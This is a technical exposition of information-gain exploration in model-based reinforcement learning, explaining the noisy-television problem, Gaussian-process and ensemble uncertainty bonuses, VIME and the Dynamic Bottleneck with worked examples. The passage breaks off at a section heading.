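# Information-gain exploration in model-based reinforcement learning: the Dynamic Bottleneck and Gaussian-process uncertainty as intrinsic reward

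## What it means to gain information about an environment's dynamics

Information-gain exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent receives one reward for doing its task and another for visiting situations where it would learn something about how its environment works. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate how much there is to learn. The Dynamic Bottleneck computes the estimate from a compressed representation of the agent's observations. Other systems take it from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each of its predictions, or from the disagreement among several neural networks. The statistician Dennis Lindley defined the quantity they try to estimate in 1956, as a measure of how much one learns from an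 experiment.

### States, actions and sparse rewards

At each time step t the environment is in some state xₜ, for example the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent chooses an action aₜ, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state xₜ₊₁ and returns a numerical task reward. The dynamics are the rule that produces the new state from the old state and the action. This rule may involve chance, and the agent does not know it at first. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given states, and learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of task rewards over an episode, usually weighted by a discount factor so that later rewards count for less. A model-free agent adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it has received. A model-based agent also fits a dynamics model to the transitions it has recorded, which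 it can use to predict where a course of action would lead before trying it.

An agent that has never received a reward has no reward signal to learn from. Agents usually explore by taking a random action some fraction of the time, or by adding Gaussian noise to their motor commands. This works well enough where rewards are frequent, but it can fail completely where they are sparse. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a 3D maze of nine rooms, started the agent in the room furthest from the goal, and gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The agent could move forward, turn fifteen degrees either way, or do nothing. With task reward alone, it never found the goal in any trial.

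An agent that acts randomly follows a random walk and spends most of its time near where it started. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites a standard test problem, a chain of n states, on which one common form of random exploration needs training time exponential in n. An agent could instead count its visits to each state and steer toward the rarely visited ones, but a plain table of counts is impractical when states are continuous. The paper gives the example of a simulated walking robot with 26 state and action dimensions, for which even ten bins per dimension would require 10²⁶ table entries.

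Intrinsic rewards are another way out. The agent computes a bonus for itself at every step and learns from the sum

r = r_task + η · r_intrinsic,

where the weight η sets how strongly it explores. The sum has a cost, which Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, spell out: it changes the problem. If the bonus never fades, the agent may end up with a policy that is good at collecting the bonus and poor at the job. So the bonus should be large where the agent still has something to learn and should go to zero once it has learned it.

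### Prediction error and the noisy television

The obvious candidate is surprise, where the bonus is the size of the error between the next state the dynamics model predicts and the one the agent observes. This error is larger in new places than in familiar ones. The method works well in video games. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, without access to the game score, the better of their two main variants collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games they tried. In the nine-room maze, adding the same kind of bonus to the task reward typically led the agent to the goal every time.

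Atari games contain little randomness, though, and the scheme depends on that. Write z = (x, a) for a state and action together, and suppose for simplicity that the next state is a single number y = f(z) + w, where f is the unknown dynamics and w is random noise with variance s². If the model predicts μ(z), its expected squared error is

(f(z) − μ(z))² + s².

More data shrinks the first term, which comes from the model's ignorance of f (epistemic uncertainty), but not the second, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty. A prediction-error bonus adds the two, so it stays large wherever s² is large, however much data the agent collects. Burda and colleagues make the same point about the logarithmic version of the bonus. Even with a perfect dynamics model, its expected value equals the entropy (roughly, the randomness) of the transition, so the agent seeks out the most random transitions it can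 find.

The standard illustration is the noisy television. An agent that earns a bonus for being surprised has no reason to leave a television showing random images. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) has a cleaner version, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture, while each cell in the right half shows 200 binary pixels set by fresh coin tosses on every visit. The best available prediction for a coin toss is 0.5, so the error in the right half can never average less than √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07, however long the model trains.

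An agent rewarded for prediction error can be drawn to noise it cannot learn to predict, such as a television showing random images. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and in the same year suggested a first fix, which was to reward the decrease in error over time instead. A later fix measured the error only on features related to what the agent can influence, which excludes a television playing in the background but not one the agent can operate with a remote control. Burda and colleagues note that a deterministic environment can look just as unpredictable if the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple for the environment, or parts of the state are hidden. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration around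 such noise as an open problem.

### Information gain as mutual information

The agent needs a measure of the epistemic part alone. Lindley studied experiments meant "to gain knowledge about the world", in the words of his abstract, rather than to reach a decision. He took entropy, H, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is, from Claude Shannon's information theory, and scored an experiment by how much its result is expected to lower the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs. The justification in terms of decisions came later, from José Bernardo in 1979, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024). In Bayesian experimental design, the field that grew out of this work, experimenters run the experiment with the highest score. For an exploring agent, the experiment is to take action a in state x, and the result is the next state.

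Let D stand for the data collected so far. The agent holds a probability distribution over the possible dynamics f given D, and the information gain of trying z is

I(f; y | D) = H(f | D) − E[H(f | y, D)],

the present uncertainty about the dynamics minus the uncertainty the agent expects to have left after seeing y. This is the mutual information between f and y, and mutual information is symmetric: what y would reveal about f equals what f would reveal about y. The same number is therefore

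I(f; y | D) = H(y | D) − H(y | f, D).

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true dynamics. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part.

For example, an agent may have two buttons to press. The first turns on a light with probability one half on each press, and the agent already knows this. The second either always turns on its light or never does, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Before the first press, each button's outcome has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms). Information gain is this entropy minus the entropy expected to remain if the agent knew the dynamics. For the first button, all 0.69 nats would remain, so the gain is zero. For the second, none would remain, because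 knowing the dynamics would determine the outcome, so the gain is 0.69 nats. One press reveals how the second button works, and the gain from pressing it again is zero. A prediction-error bonus would reward both buttons equally on the first press and would keep rewarding the random one afterwards.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed why the second form is useful in practice. Computing the first directly means measuring the entropy of a distribution over all of a model's parameters, often thousands of them and sometimes infinitely many, and recomputing it for every possible outcome of every candidate experiment. The second form involves only distributions over outcomes. It also shows that the gain is high where individual hypotheses make confident predictions that differ from one another. Houlsby and colleagues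 warn against dropping the second term because, where the noise varies from place to place, a learner that maximises H(y | D) alone has the noisy-television problem and keeps selecting the noisiest points.

The agent computes both terms from its own model, so the estimated gain is only as reliable as that model. David MacKay, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), thought that relying on a correct set of hypotheses might be the main weakness of such criteria. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), consider this dependence arguably unavoidable because the gain must be calculated before the data are collected, but they concede that simpler heuristics can work better when no accurate model is available.

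### The Gaussian formula

If every distribution involved is Gaussian, the gain has a short closed form, and most of the systems that use Gaussian processes or ensembles rest on it. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance v is ½ log(2πe·v), whatever its mean. Suppose the agent's beliefs about f(z) are Gaussian with variance σ²(z), the epistemic variance, and the noise is Gaussian with variance s². Then

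- the agent's prediction for y has variance σ²(z) + s², so H(y | D) = ½ log(2πe(σ²(z) + s²));
- once f is known only the noise remains, so H(y | f, D) = ½ log(2πe·s²).

The constants cancel in the subtraction, leaving

I(f; y | D) = ½ log(1 + σ²(z)/s²).

The information gain depends only on the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance. With an epistemic variance of 1, the gain is ½ ln 101 ≈ 2.31 nats when the noise variance is 0.01, about 0.35 nats when it is 1, and 0.005 nats when it is 100. An agent that knows how noisy the television is therefore expects to learn almost nothing from a single look at it. If the noise variance s² is the same everywhere, the formula ranks candidates in the same order as σ²(z), a case that *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) works out for Gaussian processes. The logarithm still matters when the agent adds gains together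 or weighs them against task reward, because it makes very large uncertainties count for less.

Because real states have many dimensions, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, sum the formula over the dimensions of the next state. They also sum it over the steps of a trajectory, which gives an upper bound on the information gain.

### A worked example with a Gaussian process

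The formula needs a σ²(z), and a Gaussian process (GP) supplies one. Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams, in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, define a GP as a collection of random variables of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of the unknown function at every possible input. A kernel k(z, z′) states how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The most common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, is

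k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²).

It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far an input has to move before the function can change appreciably.

After n observations, with the results in a vector **y**, the GP's beliefs about the value at a new input z are again Gaussian. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the mean and variance (for a prior mean of zero) as

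μ(z) = **k**(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − **k**(z)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**(z),

where **k**(z) lists the kernel values between z and each past input, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past inputs, and I is the identity matrix. In words, the mean is a weighted combination of past results in which nearby ones usually count most, and the variance is the prior variance minus whatever the past observations have explained. The observed values **y** appear only in the formula for the mean. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the agent can therefore work out how uncertain it would be after any set of visits without knowing what it would see there.

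Take a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single past observation at z₁. The matrix shrinks to the number 1.01, and the variance at a new point is

σ²(z) = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / 1.01.

At z₁, the kernel value is 1, so the variance is 1 − 1/1.01 ≈ 0.0099. Observing the same point again still yields ½ ln(1 + 0.0099/0.01) ≈ 0.34 nats because the first observation was noisy. One length-scale away, the kernel value is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 and its square is 0.368, so the variance is 1 − 0.368/1.01 ≈ 0.636.

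| Distance from the past observation | Epistemic variance σ² | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a repeat) | 0.0099 | 0.34 |
| half a length-scale | 0.229 | 1.59 |
| one length-scale | 0.636 | 2.08 |
| two length-scales | 0.982 | 2.30 |
| very far | 1 | 2.31 |

A new observation one length-scale away already provides about 90% of the information of one taken in wholly unknown territory, so travelling much further adds little more information. Repeated observations at the same point quickly become less informative, and after ten of them the eleventh adds about 0.05 nats. The expected squared prediction error at that point can never fall below the noise variance of 0.01.

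The gains from successive observations also add up to the information in the whole set, which Srinivas and colleagues give as ½ log|I + K/s²|, where the bars denote the determinant. For two observations at the same point, this is ½ ln 201 ≈ 2.65 nats, with 2.31 from the first and 0.34 from the second. The same paper also shows that a learner that can choose any input and always picks the one with the largest σ gains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum information possible from the same number of inputs. An agent in an environment cannot choose its inputs this freely, because it has to find a policy that reaches the state it wants through dynamics it does not yet know.

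MacKay's worry applies here to the choice of kernel. Every figure in the table depends on the length-scale ℓ. An agent that assumes too large an ℓ will treat places it has never visited as nearly known and leave them unexplored.

### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

The exact GP formulas require inverting an n × n matrix, which takes more computation as data accumulate, and standard kernels such as the RBF work poorly on inputs like images. Many systems therefore replace the GP with an ensemble of neural networks, often about five, that start from different random weights and learn to predict the next state from the same data or from random resamples of it. Their predictions converge where data are plentiful and scatter where no data constrain them, so the variance among the predictions can be used in place of σ²(z). If five networks predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some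 feature of the next state, the variance of the predictions is 0.02, and with a noise variance of 0.01 the formula gives ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55 nats. With enough data, every member of an ideal ensemble learns to predict the same average picture for a television, so the disagreement disappears even though the prediction error remains. The substitution is a heuristic, because the spread of an ensemble depends partly on how the networks were initialised and trained, whereas a GP's variance follows from its stated assumptions by the rules of probability. The networks can also all make similar predictions that are wrong.

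The first widely used version of information-gain exploration in deep learning took a different route. VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), the 2016 system of Houthooft and colleagues, uses a single Bayesian neural network as its dynamics model. Each weight in such a network has a mean and a variance instead of one fixed value, so the network as a whole represents a distribution over possible dynamics, and Houthooft and colleagues liken it to an infinite ensemble. After each transition, VIME estimates how far that one observation would shift the distribution over the weights θ, and uses the shift as the bonus:

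r = r_task + η · KL[ q(θ after) ‖ q(θ before) ].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence between exact beliefs before and after an observation, averaged over the outcomes the model considers possible, equals the mutual information. On any single transition, the divergence can be larger or smaller than this average, depending on how surprising the outcome was. Exact beliefs about a neural network's weights are intractable to compute, so VIME approximates them with an independent Gaussian for each weight (q in the formula) and uses one optimisation step to estimate the shift. It then divides the result by a typical value from recent trajectories, so the final bonus is a relative score rather than a quantity in nats.

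Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks with the rewards made sparse. A car was rewarded only for escaping a valley, a pole only while pointing upward, and a running robot only after moving forward five units. Random noise in the controls almost never reached the goal in any task, and a prediction-error bonus also did poorly, but VIME reached the goal in most cases. A wide range of η values worked, though too large a value made the agent put exploration ahead of the task and too small a value reduced the method to random noise.

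Later work suggests that poor uncertainty estimates had limited exploration. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports the same kind of experiment with a better approximation to the Bayesian network and the same policy-learning algorithm, and exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks. Barron, Ben Amor and Obst (2018), in *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model*, moved the calculation from the raw state to features the agent had already learned for estimating future reward. Their version did slightly better than VIME overall, though with only three random seeds. On a four-legged walking task with frequent rewards, both did marginally worse than the same learner without a bonus.

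VIME computes its bonus only after a transition has happened and passes it to a model-free learner. The agent must therefore find an informative state by chance before it can learn to return there, and by then it has already gained some of the information available there. Houthooft and colleagues left planning with the dynamics model to future work. Such planning requires the expected information gain of transitions the agent has not yet tried, which ½ log(1 + σ²(z)/s²) gives for any z where the model provides an uncertainty estimate.

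## How the Dynamic Bottleneck turns a compressed representation into a bonus

Standard Gaussian processes work poorly on images, and an ensemble multiplies the size of a network by the number of its members. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, looked for a cheaper way to reward information gain when the agent's only input is a screen. Their model, the Dynamic Bottleneck, compresses the current image and the chosen action into a random vector of 128 numbers. The bonus measures how far the distribution of that vector lies from a fixed reference distribution. The model has 5.15 million parameters, compared with 26.47 million for the ensemble they tested it against. (The similar term "dynamics bottleneck" refers to something else, a plateau in the performance of model-based agents.)

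### Pixels that change without mattering

Bai and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose camera picks up clouds. The clouds drift more or less at random and change many pixels, but have no effect on how the car moves. An agent rewarded for its errors in predicting raw pixels earns a bonus for the clouds. Counting visits does not help, because a familiar street under a new sky looks like one the agent has never visited. Bai and colleagues call such content dynamics-irrelevant, and in some of their experiments they imitate it by covering parts of Atari screens with boxes of random noise. The agent cannot escape noise that appears in every image by moving elsewhere, as it could with the television in the maze.

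One response is to measure novelty in a latent space (a set of learned internal features) that holds only the predictable part of each observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) calls this approach effective, but treats how to train such a space to withstand noise as an open question.

### The information-bottleneck objective

The Dynamic Bottleneck trains its latent space with the information-bottleneck principle, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 2000. Given an input and a target, the principle asks for a representation that shares as much information as possible with the target while sharing only a limited amount with the input. Here the input is the current state and action, and the target is the next state. Let S be a vector that encodes the current image, A the action, S′ the encoding of the next image, and Z the compressed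 representation. (Z is not the state–action pair z of the Gaussian formulas above.) The objective is

min −I(Z; S′) + α₁ I([S, A]; Z).

The first term favors representations that predict the next state, and the second penalizes them by α₁ per nat of information they retain about the current state and action.

A small example shows how the price removes noise. Suppose a state consists of two bits. One records whether a door is open and never changes, and the other is a fresh coin toss at every step. Both are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the action has no effect. With α₁ = 0.1, the possible representations score as follows:

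| What Z retains | I(Z; S′) | I([S, A]; Z) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the door | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| the door and the coin | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.55 |

Retaining the coin lowers the objective by 0.07 without improving prediction, so the best representation keeps only the door. This representation is best for any α₁ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the penalty for retaining the door exceeds its predictive benefit, so the best representation is empty.

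A feature is therefore "relevant" if it helps predict the next state, whether or not the agent can influence it or needs it for a task. A box of noise that changes completely in every frame has no predictive value, but a cloud that drifts by small random steps has some, because its present position roughly predicts its next one. Retaining the cloud in the representation can therefore lower the objective.

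### Three trainable terms

Neither mutual information is tractable for neural networks, so Bai and colleagues replace each with a bound that they can train by gradient descent. For the first, they train a network q to predict the next encoding from z, a sample of Z. Then

I(Z; S′) ≥ E[log q(s′ | z)] + H(S′).

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of s′ given z and the network's prediction, so better predictions tighten the bound. The trainable part, I_pred = E[log q(s′ | z)], is a log-likelihood. Since q is Gaussian, raising it mostly means reducing the squared error between the predicted and actual encoding.

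A second lower bound on the same quantity comes from contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Bai and colleagues use a version called InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced in 2018:

I_nce = E[ log ( exp h(z, s′) / Σⱼ exp h(z, sⱼ) ) ].

The function h scores how well a representation and an encoding fit together. The sum runs over the true next encoding and a set of negative samples, which are encodings drawn from other transitions in the same training batch. The network has to identify the true next encoding among 2,048 candidates. Random guessing gives I_nce = −ln 2048 ≈ −7.62, and a perfect answer gives 0. Bai and colleagues prove that the mutual information is at least ln N + I_nce, where N is the number of negatives, here 2,047. With this batch size, the lower bound therefore ranges from about 0 to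 a maximum of about 7.62 nats.

The compression term needs an upper bound, because training is meant to push it down. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution g(z | s, a) for each encoding and action. The exact mutual information would compare each of these distributions with their average over all states and actions, which is intractable. Bai and colleagues follow the variational information bottleneck of Alexander Alemi and colleagues (2017) and compare them with a standard Gaussian:

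I([S, A]; Z) ≤ I_upper = E[ KL[ g(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, I) ] ].

If g has mean μₖ and variance vₖ in dimension k, the divergence is ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + vₖ − ln vₖ − 1). It is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. A representation with that distribution for every input would carry no information about the input.

The complete training loss is

α₁ I_upper − α₂ I_pred − α₃ I_nce.

In the code that accompanies the paper *Dynamic Bottleneck*, the prediction weight α₂ is always 0.1, while α₁ is 0.1 or 0.001 and α₃ is 0.1 or 0.01, depending on the game and the kind of noise. For Ms. Pac-Man, for example, α₁ is 0.1 on the ordinary screen and 0.001 when noise boxes cover parts of it.

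### Why the encoders can collapse

The entropy H(S′) appears in the first bound but not in the loss. Bai and colleagues drop it because it does not depend on the prediction network, but it does depend on the encoder. If the encoder turns every image into the same vector, such as all zeros, the next encoding is trivial to predict, and I_pred becomes very high even though the encodings contain no information. The full bound would not rise in this way, because H(S′) falls as the encodings become alike.

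Bai and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained the encoders of the current and the next image directly on the prediction objective. Their first remedy is to train only one of them. Gradient descent updates the online encoder, which processes the current image. The momentum encoder, which processes the next one, has the same structure but follows the online encoder slowly:

θ_m ← τ θ_m + (1 − τ) θ_o, with τ = 0.999.

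Each update moves the momentum encoder's parameters θ_m a thousandth of the way toward the online parameters θ_o. If θ_o stayed fixed, halving the gap would take about 700 updates. Gradient descent can no longer make the prediction target easier by changing it directly. Both encoders could still drift toward constant encodings, which would be a perfect solution, so the momentum encoder makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

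Negative samples explicitly penalise collapse, in which all encodings are identical. The true successor then looks the same as the 2,047 alternatives, and I_nce stays at −7.62. Raising it requires giving different images different encodings.

Bai and colleagues checked these explanations on the game Alien. When they removed the contrastive term and used a single encoder for both images, the prediction objective converged very fast, the encodings became uninformative and the agent's score fell substantially. Removing only the contrastive term and keeping the momentum encoder did little harm on the ordinary screen but lowered the score when the screen contained noise boxes.

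### One transition through the network

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The input at each step is a stack of the four most recent frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. Three convolutional layers reduce these to 3,136 numbers, and a further layer reduces them to the 512-number encoding s.

The network then appends the action, written as a 1 in the position of the chosen action and 0 everywhere else. Several more layers turn the result into 256 numbers, the means and standard deviations of the 128-dimensional Gaussian g(z | s, a). During training, the network draws a sample z from this distribution. A prediction head maps z to a 512-dimensional estimate of the next encoding, with one variance shared by all dimensions.

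Meanwhile, the next stack of frames passes through the momentum encoder to give the actual next encoding s′. I_pred compares the guess with s′ directly. For I_nce, two small networks called projection heads first reduce both vectors to 128 numbers, and the score is

h(z, s′) = P_o(ŝ′)ᵀ W P_m(s′),

where ŝ′ is the guess, P_o and P_m are the projection heads, and W is a learned matrix. P_m follows P_o by the same kind of slow average as the encoders.

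The contrastive test cannot replace the prediction term. Without I_pred, the agent's performance in Alien became much worse and less stable. Bai and colleagues suggest that some of the relevant information had ended up in the projection heads instead of in z, which is used to compute the bonus.

### From information gain to a computable bonus

The bonus starts from an ideal definition. Let Θ be the parameters of the Dynamic Bottleneck, treated as uncertain, with a probability distribution that depends on the data D collected so far. The ideal bonus is

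r(s, a) = I(Θ; (s, a, S′) | D)^(1/2).

This bonus is the square root of the information gain defined earlier, with the model's parameters in place of the unknown dynamics. When the gain is small, the Gaussian formula makes it roughly proportional to the epistemic variance, so the bonus is roughly proportional to the epistemic standard deviation. Bonuses in the theory of optimistic exploration usually have this scale, and Bai and colleagues prove that the ideal bonus approximately matches two of them in simple settings.

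The agent cannot compute this quantity because the trained network has a single set of parameters instead of a distribution over them, and because the next state is unknown until the agent acts. Bai and colleagues address both problems with one inequality and two approximations.

The inequality is the data-processing inequality, according to which processing data cannot add information. Whatever a function of the transition reveals about Θ, the transition itself reveals at least as much. Bai and colleagues choose the representation z as the function, which gives

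r(s, a) ≥ [ H(z | D) − H(z | Θ, D) ]^(1/2) = [ E_Θ KL[ g(z | s, a) ‖ g_margin ] ]^(1/2).

Here g_margin is the average of g(z | s, a) over the parameter settings that are plausible given the data. Like ensemble disagreement, the expression is large where plausible models represent the same state and action differently.

Computing g_margin would still require the distribution over Θ, so Bai and colleagues replace g_margin with the standard Gaussian N(0, I), because the compression term already pulls the representation toward that Gaussian during training. But training pulls on the average over all the states and actions the agent has visited, whereas g_margin is an average over models for a single state and action. With this substitution, the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the ideal bonus.

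The other approximation replaces the expectation over Θ with the one trained network. This leaves

r̂(s, a) = KL[ g(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, I) ]^(1/2),

which compares one network's output with a fixed distribution and no longer contains any spread among plausible models. It is cheap, because the divergence has the closed form given above and takes one pass through the encoder and the layers that produce g. Neither the predicted nor the actual next encoding enters the calculation.

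Suppose that, for some image and action, 118 of the 128 dimensions match the standard Gaussian and the other 10 each have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Each of the 10 contributes ½ (2.25 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1) ≈ 1.44 nats to the divergence. The divergence is therefore about 14.4 nats, and the bonus, its square root, is about 3.8. If 40 dimensions differed like this, the divergence would be four times as large, about 57.7 nats, but the bonus would only double, to 7.6.

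The published code for *Dynamic Bottleneck* omits the square root in the formula. Its reward function adds up the divergence over the 128 dimensions and returns the sum. An agent running this code would therefore receive four times as large a bonus in the second situation as in the first, instead of twice as large. The code later divides all bonuses by a common scale, which leaves that ratio unchanged.

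The divergence in the bonus also appears in I_upper. Model training reduces it on the transitions the agent has collected, while the policy is rewarded for reaching transitions where it is high.

### The training loop

Bai and colleagues train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. As implemented in the code, each round of training goes as follows:

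1. The current policy plays 128 copies of the game in parallel for 128 steps each, which yields 16,384 transitions.
2. The Dynamic Bottleneck computes a bonus for every transition from its image and action.
3. The program divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sum, so that their scale stays stable as the model changes.
4. PPO makes three passes over the data in batches of 2,048 transitions, updating the policy and its estimates of future bonus. The same batches train the Dynamic Bottleneck.

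The next round then starts with fresh data from the updated policy.

The agent receives no task reward. By default, the code gives the game score a weight of 0 and the bonus a weight of 1, and Bai and colleagues use the scores only to evaluate the learned behaviour. The sum of future bonuses continues past the end of a game, so dying affects that sum only by changing the bonuses the agent collects afterwards.

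The agent also does no planning. It never uses the Dynamic Bottleneck to simulate a course of action, and the policy does not take z as input, since it processes the frames with its own convolutional layers. The method is model-based only in that a learned dynamics model supplies the reward. As with VIME, the agent must encounter a rewarding situation before PPO can train it to return. The bonus depends only on the current image and action, so the agent could in principle score every available action before choosing one, but the algorithm does not do this.

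### Curiosity-Bottleneck and the variational dynamics model

*Curiosity-Bottleneck* (Kim, Nam et al., 2019) had already used the divergence from a standard Gaussian as an exploration bonus. It computes the divergence for a representation of the current image alone, without the action. It also trains the representation to predict a different target, the value of a state, meaning the task reward the agent can expect from there on. In the paper's example, a robot makes its way through a crowded street. The faces it passes are always new but have no bearing on whether it reaches its destination, so a representation trained to predict value can discard them.

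This filter works only after the agent has found some task reward. Until then, the value to be predicted is zero everywhere, and Kim and colleagues explain that the bonus responds to anything rare, including distractions. Bai and colleagues set the task reward to zero when they used Curiosity-Bottleneck as a baseline, so the method lacked the signal it needs to learn what to ignore.

Kim and colleagues also give direct evidence that the divergence can track rarity. They trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, after removing between 10% and 90% of the images of one class. The more images of that class they kept, the lower the divergence on new images of it. They then built a grid world in which boxes of noise appeared whenever the agent stood still for a while or, in another version, came near a corner. Agents with other bonuses often stopped moving or stayed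 in the corners. The Curiosity-Bottleneck agent learned to ignore the boxes and collected far more reward.

*Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau, 2020) had already applied the information bottleneck to learning dynamics. Its bonus depends on how far a new representation lies from its nearest neighbours among earlier ones, and finding those neighbours requires more computation with every step the agent takes. Bai and colleagues note that this method, too, needs task reward.

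A year before the Dynamic Bottleneck, some of the same researchers tried to model randomness instead of discarding it. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also uses a 128-dimensional Gaussian latent vector, but infers it in training from the whole transition, including the next state. The vector can therefore encode information that the current state and action don't determine, such as which of several possible outcomes occurred. In the Dynamic Bottleneck, z depends only on the current state and action, so it can encode only what they determine. The earlier model takes its image features from a convolutional network with fixed random weights, which prevents the network from collapsing but also from learning to discard noise.

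The 2020 paper illustrates the model with handwritten digits. A 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by any digit from 2 to 9, all equally likely. Given a 1, an ensemble of three networks produced blurred averages of the possible successors, while the variational model generated clear digits from 2 to 9 in nearly equal proportions. The blur is a failure for generating images, but it is closer to what a disagreement bonus needs, as in the television example.

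The bonus in the earlier model is an upper bound on −log p(s′ | s, a), the surprise at the observed transition, that tightens as the agent draws more latent samples. Even under a perfect model, the surprise would be higher for the successor of a 1 than for that of a 0, by ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats on average if the handwriting is equally variable in both cases. This is the noisy-television problem again, and the paper acknowledges that the bonus is high both in places the agent has rarely explored and in places where the dynamics are random.

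## Does the Dynamic Bottleneck bonus measure information gain?

The Dynamic Bottleneck's ideal bonus is the square root of an information gain, but its agents receive a computed bonus, the square root of a divergence between one network's output and a fixed Gaussian. Bai and colleagues prove their theorems for the ideal bonus and run their experiments with the computed one, so the theorems help explain the experiments only if the two bonuses behave alike. The equations give little reason to expect that they do. The computed bonus mostly reflects how unusual a situation is among the agent's recent experiences, which often correlates with how much the agent could learn there but is not the same quantity.

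### The ideal bonus in linear problems

An optimistic agent adds to its estimate of each action's value a margin that grows with its uncertainty, so it tries whatever might still turn out to be good. LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that Chi Jin and colleagues published in 2020, does this in linear problems, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a known feature vector η(s, a). (This η has nothing to do with the weight on the intrinsic reward.) Its upper-confidence bonus is

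r_ucb = β [ηᵀ Λ⁻¹ η]^(1/2), with Λ = Σᵢ ηᵢηᵢᵀ + λI,

where β and λ are positive constants and the sum runs over all past transitions. Λ is large along combinations of features that the agent has tried often, which makes the bonus small there. With this bonus, LSVI-UCB has near-optimal worst-case regret, where regret is the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy.

Bai and colleagues show that the ideal bonus lies between two fixed multiples of r_ucb, and the larger multiple is √2 ≈ 1.41 times the smaller. They treat the dynamics model as a Bayesian linear regression that predicts the next state, a vector of c numbers, as Wη plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each entry of the unknown matrix W has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Given the data, the posterior for each row of W is Gaussian with covariance Λ⁻¹.

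One more transition with features η changes Λ to Λ + ηηᵀ. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its covariance's determinant plus a constant, so each row contributes a gain of

½ log det(Λ + ηηᵀ) − ½ log det Λ.

The matrix determinant lemma states that det(Λ + ηηᵀ) = det(Λ) · (1 + ηᵀΛ⁻¹η). The determinant of Λ cancels, and summing over the c rows gives

I = (c/2) log(1 + x), where x = ηᵀΛ⁻¹η.

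This is the Gaussian formula again, with epistemic variance x and noise variance 1. The last step uses the inequality x/2 ≤ log(1 + x) ≤ x. Taking square roots then gives

√(c/4) · √x ≤ I^(1/2) ≤ √(c/2) · √x,

and √x is the upper-confidence bonus without its constant β.

Bai and colleagues apply the inequality for x between 0 and 1, a range they ensure by assuming λ = 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1. The right half holds for every x ≥ 0, but the left half holds only up to about x = 2.51. With λ = 0.1, for example, an untried feature vector of length 1 has x = 10, and log 11 ≈ 2.40 is less than x/2 = 5.

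They call the derivation approximate because it covers only the prediction term of the training loss and leaves out the contrastive one. It also takes the features η as given, whereas the real model learns its encoder during training. They add that the ideal bonus would give the same regret as LSVI-UCB, by a similar proof. That guarantee is for an agent trying to collect task reward, which the agents in their experiments never receive.

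### The ideal bonus as a visit count

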